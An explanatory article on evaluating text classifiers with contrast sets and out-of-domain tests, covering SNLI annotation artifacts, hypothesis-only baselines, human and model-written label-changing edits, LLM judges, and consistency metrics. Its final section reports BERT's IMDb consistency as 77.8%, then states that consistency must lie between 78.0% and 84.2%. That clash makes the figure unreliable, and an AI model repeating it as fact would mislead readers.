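# Contrast Sets and Out-of-Domain Tests for Text Classifiers

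## What an ordinary test score leaves unmeasured

Contrast sets and out-of-domain tests are two ways of testing a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples from the same dataset as its training data, but this accuracy can be high even when the classifier has learned little of the task. A contrast set consists of a test example and slightly edited versions of it, which typically have a different correct label. An out-of-domain test uses data for the same task from another source, such as product reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews.

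### Training and testing on one dataset

To build a classifier, developers gather texts with known labels and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. A large classifier can reach a near-perfect match by memorising its examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, commonly by splitting the dataset at random, and measure accuracy only on those. A test on held-out examples from the same source as the training data is called an in-distribution test. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, note that most evaluation in the field assumes training and test examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same pool.

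A random split exposes memorisation but not reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole pool, because shuffling spreads the pattern evenly over the training and test parts. Suppose nearly all the unfavourable reviews in a dataset mention a refund and hardly any favourable ones do. The same will be true in the test part, so a classifier that has learned only to look for the word "refund" will score highly there, even though it would be useless on a site whose customers cannot return anything.

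### Two tasks and six datasets

Most of the research on this problem concerns two tasks. In sentiment classification, the classifier decides whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. One sentence in a standard dataset is "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor." Its correct label is negative, although four of the words in the sentence would normally be praise. In entailment classification, also known as natural language inference or NLI, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the hypothesis. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport."

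Six datasets recur throughout the literature:

- IMDb holds 50,000 full-length film reviews by members of the public, which Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) released as the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds 11,855 single sentences from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes; Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had crowd workers label them.
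- Amazon is a collection of product reviews with ratings of one to five stars.
- Yelp is a collection of reviews of restaurants and other businesses.
- SNLI holds 570,152 sentence pairs, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built on captions of photographs.
- MultiNLI holds about 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, only five of which occur in the training data; it comes from Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

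Maas and colleagues put no film in both the training and the test half of IMDb, so that a classifier could not score better by memorizing that a certain character's name goes with bad reviews. Bowman and colleagues likewise kept each photo caption in only one part of SNLI. These precautions stop particular items from leaking across the split, but they don't remove patterns that run through the whole dataset. For example, IMDb's labelled reviews all rate the film either 4 or lower out of 10, or 7 or higher, so a classifier can do very well on IMDb without being trained or tested on lukewarm reviews.

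### Annotation artifacts

The patterns in SNLI are less obvious and better documented. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without the photo and wrote three alternative captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In the instructions' example, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the alternatives were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

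Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that the workers adopted rules of thumb to work quickly. To contradict a caption, workers could write that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity, or mention a cat, since many of the photos showed dogs. For entailed sentences they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and for neutral ones they added a purpose or a cause. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. An artifact results from how a dataset was made and predicts the label without being a reason for it.

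The artifacts show up when one divides the number of times a word occurs under a given label by the number of times it occurs in total. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, did this on part of SNLI and found that contradictions contained 84% of the occurrences of "sleeping", 81% of "tv", 81% of "couch" and 93% of "Nobody". The figure for "couch" suggests that the worked example in the instructions influenced the wording. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Entailment doesn't require this, since "A man is napping on a bench" entails "The man is sleeping".

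To see how much a classifier can gain from such words, researchers train one on the hypothesis alone, called a hypothesis-only baseline. It should do little better than guess, because an entailment label describes a relation between two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues trained one with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that considers only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and ran the same check on nine other datasets. Their baseline beat the most common label on six of the ten. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which people had written hypotheses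 specifically for the dataset.

A classifier can succeed without the premise by using knowledge of the world rather than an artifact. For example, one of the ten datasets contains hypotheses of the form "Experts were sentient", which are true in practically any context. Poliak and colleagues treat reliance on such knowledge as a separate, more forgivable kind of bias.

To test whether classifiers that see both sentences also rely on artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full entailment models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That seems right, but 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would score, so the model must also have used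 the premise. Some of the hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a contrary result. When the premises were removed from MultiNLI at test time, the accuracy of BERT and two related pretrained language models fell to that of always choosing the most common label, while an older type of network still got up to 45% right. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models had been trained on pairs, and they may have defaulted to one label only because the input was unfamiliar. Still, an artifact in the data does not prove that a given classifier depends on it.

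The problem also appears when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. These classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same method on the human-written original. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 version. Creators of new datasets now sometimes run this check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an entailment dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A low score is stronger evidence when the classifier was trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, because otherwise it has had no chance to learn which of their words give away the label.

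Deleting the offending examples can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed examples, where it would become an artifact.

### Gaps in the data

Gardner and colleagues explain the general problem with a two-dimensional drawing. Each point is a possible example, coloured by its correct label, and the true border between the colours winds in and out. If the people who collected the dataset missed some regions, and the border's bends lie mostly in those regions, a nearly straight line will separate the points they collected. The line will also do well on the test, because a random split takes its test points from the regions they covered. In SNLI, entailment examples with the word "sleeping" are one of the missed regions, and the rule that "sleeping" means contradiction is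 part of the straight line.

A test set can't fill every gap because language varies in too many ways, and collecting more data by the same procedure reproduces the same gaps. The proposal is to take one test example, called the pivot, and fill in a small disc around it. Let x be the pivot, d a measure of distance between texts and ε a small radius. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all pairs (x′, y′) for which d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set is any sample from that set, usually one in which y′ differs from the pivot's label. If the classifier's straight-line boundary cuts through the disc in the wrong place, the classifier will mislabel some of the new points.

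The drawing is less precise than the notation suggests, because there is no agreed measure of distance between two sentences. Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge what counts as a small change.

### Testing close by and testing far away

If "males" is changed to "females" in the premise of the earlier soccer example, "Some men are playing a sport" no longer follows. A hypothesis-only classifier must give both versions the same answer because the hypothesis has not changed, so it cannot get both right. Contrast sets counter artifacts in this way, by changing the label while keeping the words that gave away the original one.

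An out-of-domain test uses text from a different source than the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that such text is unlikely to contain the same accidental patterns, so a classifier that depends on them should lose accuracy. But the test can't expose that dependence if the new source shares the patterns. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from the five genres of its training data and a "mismatched" one from the other five. The fastText baseline, which saw only the hypotheses, scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second. The topics had changed, but crowd workers had written all the hypotheses under much the same instructions, and they showed the same writing habits in the new genres.

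Contrast sets are easy to confuse with several other tests that also alter text. An adversarial example is an input modified so that a particular model changes its answer while the correct label stays the same. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the methodological opposite of a contrast set, which changes the correct label and is written without consulting any model. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual attack methods, among them typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. The same changes can also be made without targeting a model. Replacing "soccer" with "football" in the example is such a label-preserving edit, and it tests whether the classifier's answer stays the same. These edits reveal whether a classifier reacts to changes it should ignore, while contrast sets reveal whether it misses changes that matter.

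A challenge set is a test set selected or written to be hard in a known way. The best-known one for entailment, HANS, consists of sentence pairs built from templates, in which the hypothesis repeats words of the premise but does not follow from it. "The judge beside the lawyer smiled" and "The lawyer smiled" would be such a pair. Many challenge sets consist of new text, whereas a contrast set consists of edited examples from the original test set and is meant to test only what that test set was already supposed to measure. The distinction is not strict. One challenge set for MultiNLI adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which is also an edit of existing examples that preserves their labels.

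### Background shift and semantic shift

Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the pool the training data is drawn from and the pool the test data is drawn from. Li and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs, called covariate shift, from a change in how often each label occurs. For example, IMDb reviews are half positive and half negative. A website where four in five reviews are positive would differ from IMDb in label frequency, even if the reviews read the same.

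Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide changes in the inputs further. They treat a text as a combination of background features b, which are independent of the correct label y (p(b | y) = p(b)), and semantic features s, which depend on it (p(s | y) ≠ p(s)). A move from IMDb to book reviews on GoodReads is mainly a background shift, since "movie" becomes "book" while "best" and "beautifully" still signal approval. A semantic shift occurs when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers, a category it has never had to recognise. They leave out texts meant for another task, arguing that users generally know what a system is for.

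Under this scheme, most out-of-domain tests are background shifts. IMDb reviews that people have minimally rewritten to reverse the sentiment count as a semantic shift, because the rewriting changes the words that carry the label. The paper also measures how well software can detect each kind of shifted text. One method flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 96.9 at telling SST sentences from IMDb reviews, but only 53.5 at telling the rewritten IMDb reviews from ordinary ones. A second method, based on the classifier's own confidence, scored 63.7 on the rewritten reviews. The edited texts are therefore close to the originals, and a system that screens its inputs for unfamiliar text would let most of them through.

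The scheme has limits. Its authors acknowledge that the two kinds of shift often occur together, and they classify each case by whichever seems to dominate. Li and colleagues add that people express sentiment differently in tweets and in film reviews, so a change of genre can alter the semantic features too. The scheme also has no natural place for artifacts, because it defines both kinds of feature by their true relation to the label, not their relation to it in a particular dataset. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a third term, biased features, for features that are irrelevant to the task in general but predict the label in the training data. One example is the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis, which a model can use to predict the label without comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

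## Writing label-changing edits

An editor writes a contrast set by making small edits to texts so that their correct labels change. Someone then has to confirm that each label did change. Dataset creators, crowd workers and computer programs have all done this work, with very different costs and error rates.

### The expert procedure

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, including IMDb but not SNLI or MultiNLI. In most cases the editors had also created the original dataset, and Gardner and colleagues recommend this. A dataset's creators know best what they meant to test and which examples would fall outside its scope, and both are hard to explain to crowd workers. The extra work is also small compared with creating a dataset.

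The editors first list the phenomena that the dataset should test. MATRES, for example, is a dataset in which a program must work out which of two events in a news story happened first. Its editors varied the order in which the text mentions the events, the tense of the verbs, and linking words such as "before" and "once". The list keeps editors from introducing difficulties that the original test set does not contain. It also lets them record which phenomenon each edit targets, so that developers can count a model's errors by type. Some datasets are not suited to such a list. BoolQ, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, which were not designed to cover particular phenomena.

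The editors then draw pivots from the test set and edit each one according to the list. They keep the edits small so that most of the dataset's artifacts stay in place. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast examples out of the training data because a classifier trained on them might learn simple patterns in the edits.

Each edited example needs a new label, and the editor's intention is not enough to establish it. For PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against debatable claims, one annotator spent about a minute negating each claim, and two others spent a minute each deciding whether the argument now supported or opposed it. For four of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on at least 100 original examples and an edited version of each, and nobody answered examples they had written. On IMDb they labelled 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews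 correctly, so the new labels were about as clear as the old ones.

Editors write label-changing edits without consulting a model. An editor who can see a classifier's answers will drift towards edits that it gets wrong, and the contrast set will reflect that classifier's particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues do let editors run a model on a handful of trial edits to decide which phenomena to focus on, as long as they keep this separate from the actual writing. To avoid the same bias, they recommend publishing a contrast set together with the dataset, before anyone has built models for it. They released their own ten contrast sets later than that, which they consider worse but still better than having only an ordinary test set.

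For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average, so 1,000 edits would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Edits for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, took about 15 minutes each. For example, in "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". The editor changed it to "with great urgency", which modifies "demanded". Few sentences in the test set allow such a swap, and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical annotation by hand after each one.

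### Two edited film reviews

Film reviews also took longer than average. Three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits of 588 IMDb reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. They had to reverse each review's sentiment with minimal changes while keeping the text coherent and factually consistent.

One of the negative examples is 35 words long. The reviewer had high hopes for the film despite a bad review in the newspaper, "was extremely tolerant" and sat through to the end, and then "felt quite sick". The annotator changed only two words, replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy". The review is now positive but still contains the phrase "bad review". A classifier that takes "bad" as a sign of a negative opinion will get the original right for a poor reason and may get the edited version wrong. The edit is slightly unnatural, since people rarely say that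 they "sat through" a film they enjoyed.

Longer reviews require more decisions. In another example, the reviewer praises a collection of eleven short films but criticises one director's contribution. To make the review negative, the annotator changed "greatest" to "most horrendous" and "rich" to "low budgeted", and turned a remark about eleven personal tributes into a complaint that the films are all the same. The annotator also changed the description of the criticised contribution from "really the weakest part" of a good film to "not the weakest part" of a bad one. A remark crediting the film with freedom of speech was kept, so the negative review contains some praise, as many real ones do.

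### Crowdsourced edits of film reviews

A year before this work, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make similar edits for both training and testing. Examples that people have minimally rewritten to fit a different given label are known as counterfactually revised data. Gardner and colleagues later chose their IMDb pivots from the reviews the crowd workers had edited, so that others could compare the experts' edits with the crowd's.

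Kaushik and colleagues recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the US and had completed at least 500 tasks, with more than 97% approved. To keep the job manageable, they excluded the longest 20% of IMDb reviews, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They gave each review to two workers, who had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The last instruction was meant to preserve words that merely accompany the label, such as the name of a genre. Workers had no reason to change these, so the same words now appear under both labels.

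Over four weeks, Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. For 60 of the original reviews they approved neither version, which left 2,440. For each of these they kept one revised version, chosen at random. They found eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Original wording | Revised wording |
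|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a "deep and realistic view" | the same adjectives in scare quotes, with "who are they kidding?" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | the same, plus "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes" |
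| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Taking a different perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

These kinds of edits differ in how hard they are for a classifier. A worker who puts "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes turns praise into mockery without removing either word. By contrast, a classifier that only counts favourable and unfavourable words could handle many of the replaced modifiers. Such easy replacements seem to have been common. When workers made negative reviews positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they added most often included "great", "good" and "best".

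Because two workers had revised each review, Kaushik and colleagues could measure how far the workers agreed on what to change. They marked the positions in the original review where each worker had replaced or inserted something. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions, which is the number that both workers changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. Agreement was 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and 16.2% for the longest reviews, of just over 300 tokens.

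Agreement can be low even when the workers edit well, because there are usually several ways to reverse a review's sentiment. The measure counts a disagreement when one worker changes "highly" and the other changes the next word, "fascinating". Kaushik and colleagues suggest that comparing originals with revisions can help show which aspects of a text are causally relevant to its label. But if two people reverse the same review by changing mostly different words, each revision shows one set of changes that was enough, not the full set of words that matter. A classifier may also pass on one version and fail on the other, which is a reason to write more than one edit per pivot.

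In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise each review. Kaushik and colleagues paid them $0.65 per revision, or $7.80 an hour at that pace, and $0.15 for each check of someone else's work. The whole study, including the entailment data, cost $10,778.14.

### Revising premises and hypotheses separately

For entailment, Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. In a separate task, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice in the same way. Each original pair thus produced four new ones.

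One premise was "Students are inside of a lecture hall", which entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. In an example from the other task, the premise described an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd, and the hypothesis was "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". The worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise. The hypothesis might now be true or false, so the correct label became neutral.

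An entailment contrast set made only by editing hypotheses is a weaker test for artifacts, because workers who write a new hypothesis can fall back on the same habits as the people who wrote SNLI's original hypotheses. For example, "no" was among the words workers added most often when turning entailment into contradiction. Rewriting the premise rules this out because the hypothesis stays the same, as in the earlier soccer example. A hypothesis-only network trained on SNLI correctly labelled 53.2% of the pairs with revised hypotheses but only 15.4% of those with revised premises. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.6% on either.

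A different group of workers checked the entailment edits, with three workers assigned to each pair. Kaushik and colleagues accepted the workers' verdict if all three agreed and otherwise decided themselves. They kept an original pair only when it had valid revisions of both kinds for both new labels, and discarded about 9% of the data. This figure is not comparable to the 2% of reviews they rejected, because a single invalid revision caused the valid revisions of the same pair to be discarded too.

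Some doubtful labels remained. One original premise describes a young man in front of a grill, and SNLI labels the hypothesis "A man is outside" as entailed. The worker replaced the grill with a chair to make the label neutral. But people also grill indoors, so the original pair was arguably neutral already, and the edit changed only how likely the hypothesis was.

Human edits can also introduce new patterns. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the entailment data, it did little or no better than always choosing the more common answer. The revised reviews evidently share some features that the originals lack, though an untrained reader might not notice them.

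### The objection to automatic edits, and a grammar-based answer

Both procedures take many hours of human work, which makes automation attractive. Gardner and colleagues doubted that much of the work could be automated. Programs can easily produce label-preserving edits such as paraphrases, but making edits that change the label usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". To make a positive review negative with few changes, a program has to find the words that make it positive and predict how replacing them will affect the whole review. If a program can do this reliably, it can presumably classify reviews too, and we will learn little about similar programs by testing them on its edits. If it can't, some of the labels in the test will be wrong.

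The objection is weaker where a rule determines how an edit affects the label. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo et al., 2020) applies this idea to entailment data. Its system, LIT, relies on the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written description of English that took more than twenty years to develop. A parser uses this grammar to convert a sentence into a representation of its structure and meaning. LIT changes the representation, for example by altering the tense, and the grammar then generates all the sentences that express the new meaning. LIT keeps the sentence to which the language model GPT-2 assigns the highest probability.

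LIT can make seven kinds of change, including negation, questions, and swapping subject and object, and can combine them. The entailment experiments used four. Adding "may" to the premise turns entailment or contradiction into neutral. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not. Putting one sentence in the past and the other in the future has the same effect, on the assumption that events at different times seldom affect each other. The other two changes, to the passive voice and to the form "It is Alice who…", do not change the label.

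This method takes little effort and works at scale. The "may" rule alone produced about 48,000 pairs from SNLI's training data. However, LIT could transform only about 20% of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, and its grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences. The labelling rules also have exceptions. For example, "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating" even though the tenses differ. When three experts checked 100 transformed pairs, they agreed with 92% of the labels for label-preserving changes but only 76% for label-changing ones.

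Another problem with using LIT's edits as a test is that both label-changing rules lead to the label neutral, so a classifier could do well by answering "neutral" whenever the premise contains "may". The rule itself creates this annotation artifact. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on such edits may simply memorise the trick.

### Edits written by language models

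Language models allow a different answer to the objection. A model that writes a test needs to be better than the classifier under test, but it doesn't need to be perfect. Its task is also easier than the classifier's in one respect, because it is given the label the new text should have.

*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) combines a search engine with a language model. It first searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original text but point to a different label. For a review calling a film a "just plain boring sequel", it found "The most delightful trailer ever". The search component was trained on the crowdsourced edits of Kaushik and colleagues, which pair original reviews with reversed versions. CORE then extracts the main words from the retrieved sentences and gives them to GPT-3, along with the original text, four worked examples and the instructions that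 Kaushik and colleagues wrote for their crowd workers.

The words borrowed from the search results make the edits more varied. Without them, GPT-3 often just inserted a negation, changing "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". With them, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". But the edits also differed much more from the originals. CORE's film reviews had an edit distance score of 0.51, compared with 0.16 for the crowd workers' versions.

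The bigger problem was that many labels were wrong. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand and found errors in 41% for IMDb and 40% for MultiNLI. They had designed CORE to produce training data, which can be useful despite many errors. A test set with this many errors would be unusable, since a perfect classifier would score only about 60%. They also tried giving the search results to crowd workers instead of GPT-3, so the program supplied ideas and a person changed the label. The workers' edits became more varied, though again less close to the originals.

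Edits by newer models still need checking. In *Truth or Twist*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edit texts from SST, SNLI and a collection of news articles, using two prompting methods. They asked 90 native English speakers to label samples of 45 edited texts. These speakers found that the label had changed in only 42% to 73% of the SST edits, depending on the model and method, but in all of the SNLI edits.

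The perfect score for SNLI is somewhat doubtful, as Wang and colleagues suspect that readers reacted to conspicuous new words. A model can also make the task easy by ignoring the requirement to change only a little. In their example, the premise describes a choir singing in a church, and the model replaced the hypothesis "The church has cracks in the ceiling" with "The church is completely empty and silent". The new hypothesis clearly contradicts the premise, but it keeps little of the original sentence, so the pair is of little use for testing the decision boundary near the original. The models in this study had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones, so their error rates may not apply to those.

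Even so, some researchers check few of their edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI edits by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, covering all six possible label changes. The researchers reviewed a random 10% by hand and judged the quality to be consistently high. They skipped the automatic check they had considered, so the other 2,700 labels went unchecked. Gemini also edited only the hypotheses, so any patterns in its writing could help a classifier guess the new label.

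### Language models as judges

Models often disagree with people about whether a model-written edit changes the label. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with human readers. Even the best-matched judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of edits they classified as label-changing. The judges classified far fewer edits this way than people did on SNLI, but more on SST in nine of the ten combinations of editing model and method. Correcting for a constant bias would therefore not help.

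Classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset's labelled examples were among the least reliable judges, even though they generally scored highest on the ordinary test. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the dataset may bias them. Reliance on artifacts could also explain the result, because edits that preserve artifacts would mislead the judge in the same way as the classifier under test. The most reliable judges had no training on the dataset and came from a different model family than the editing model.

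*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, November 2026) tested a stricter arrangement in its study of concept probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept such as sentiment from a language model's internal activity. Some of the test material came from CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. Five other workers had labelled the opinions in every version, so Klein could check model judges against human labels.

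Klein used two judges, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and gave them the two versions of each review in random order, without indicating which was the edit or what it was supposed to change. An edit passed only if both judges found that the intended opinion had changed and the other had not, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Of the 529 edits checked, 89 had failed to change the intended label, according to the human majority. The judges rejected 84% of these failures, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all 529 edits. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for reasons the human labels did not cover, such as poor fluency.

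The edits showed that probes with equal accuracy can measure different things. The probes for service sentiment were trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service usually agreed. When an edit changed only the comments on the food, some of these probes shifted most of the way towards the opposite score.

Losing half of the correct edits matters mainly if the loss is not random, since an editor could otherwise write twice as many. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that it was not random in a related kind of test. They studied pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one sentence labeled acceptable and the other unacceptable. Three recent models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, judged which sentence in each pair was better. On the English pairs, their choices matched the human majority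 about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label most people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. These percentages are rough, because only 19 of the 348 English pairs were of this kind. When most labels are right, a judge that approves nearly all of them will look accurate even if it misses most of the wrong ones.

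Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more of the bad pairs, but it also flagged many good ones. The flagged good pairs were unusually hard for language models. Across English and Quebec French, ten smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that the main filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything the filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. Tang and Qu think the judging models and the tested models may share preferences because they learned from similar text, though their data cannot confirm this.

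Judging grammatical acceptability is a different task from judging sentiment or entailment, and nobody has shown the same effect for contrast sets. Model judges can also agree well with people on other questions. In *iFlip* (2026), human and model ratings of the quality of edited texts had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But those edits aimed to change a model's prediction, not the correct label, so the result does not show that a model can verify labels. Tang and Qu recommend sending the items that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. For a contrast set, this would save some labour without removing hard examples on a model's judgement alone. People would still need to check a sample of the accepted edits, because model judges miss some wrong labels.

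## Scoring a contrast set

Researchers usually report the classifier's accuracy on the edited examples and compare it with its accuracy on the originals. They also report contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every member correctly. Consistency is harder to interpret, because it depends on the number of labels and the size of the sets as well as on how the classifier responds to the edits.

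### Definitions

Let B(x) be the local decision boundary around a pivot x, that is, the set of nearby texts x′ paired with their correct labels y′. The contrast set C(x) is a finite sample from B(x) that includes the pivot itself. If f(x′) is the label the classifier gives to x′, let g(x) = 1 when f(x′) = y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in C(x), and g(x) = 0 otherwise. For n pivots,

consistency = (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)) / n.

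*Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), which edits questions automatically, gives a contrast set one point if the classifier gets everything in it right and zero otherwise. A set with four correct answers out of five therefore scores zero.

Johnson and Marasović (2023) point out in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that some researchers use "contrast set" for the edited examples alone. Whether the pivot is included affects the consistency score. If each pivot has one edit and the pivot is left out, consistency is the same as accuracy on the edits.

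### Guessing and constant answers

Suppose there are two labels, and each contrast set is a pair whose members have different labels. A classifier that never changes its answer within a pair gets one member right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Flipping a coin for each example gives the same 50% accuracy on average, but it gets both members right in a quarter of the pairs, so its consistency is 25%.

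Guessing is less likely to get a whole set right when there are more labels or the set is larger. Entailment has three labels, so guessing gets both members of a pair right one time in nine. In the entailment data of Kaushik and colleagues, where each original has four revisions, it would get all five right one time in 243.

A model can beat guessing on accuracy and do much worse than guessing on consistency. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei et al., 2026) tested 40 models that choose from a fixed list of options. Its contrast groups mostly consist of cases that differ in one decisive detail. Guessing would score 39.6% on accuracy and 16.1% on consistency. All 40 models beat guessing on accuracy, but 19 did worse than guessing on consistency. One of the 19 scored 41.1% on accuracy and only 3.5% on consistency. Some of the others lost points because they could not process certain inputs, but this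 model could process all of them. It probably scored so low on consistency because it often gave the same answer to cases that needed different ones.

A model can respond to the edit and still fail the pair. In one pair, a higher shipping fee moves the total price from one cent below a limit to one cent above it. A model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes, the listing qualifies" a probability of 0.86 before the change and 0.84 after it. The probability moved in the right direction, but the answer was "yes" both times. Across 2,400 pairs with yes-or-no answers, this model gave "yes" a higher probability for the member where "yes" was correct in 92.3% of pairs, but answered both members correctly in only 74.1%. Zhuang and colleagues found that using the probability cut-off that gave the most correct pairs raised the score only to 74.2%.

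### The lowest possible consistency

Gardner and colleagues' IMDb test has 488 contrast sets, each with one original review and one edited version. BERT scored 93.8% on originals and 84.2% on edits, and its consistency was 77.8%. The two accuracies limit the range of possible consistency scores, and knowing that range helps in interpreting the 77.8%.

Let a be the accuracy on originals and b the accuracy on edits. A pair fails if the classifier gets the original wrong, the edit wrong, or both. It gets the original wrong in a share 1 − a of the pairs and the edit wrong in a share 1 − b. The share of failed pairs is largest when these errors never fall in the same pair, and then it is (1 − a) + (1 − b). Consistency can therefore be no lower than

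1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1.

Contrast consistency can be no higher than the smaller of the two accuracies, a and b. For IMDb, it must lie between 78.0% and 84.2%, but finding the exact value requires scoring the pairs, because the two accuracies do not determine it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that this limit on the two accuracies holds for paired tests in general.

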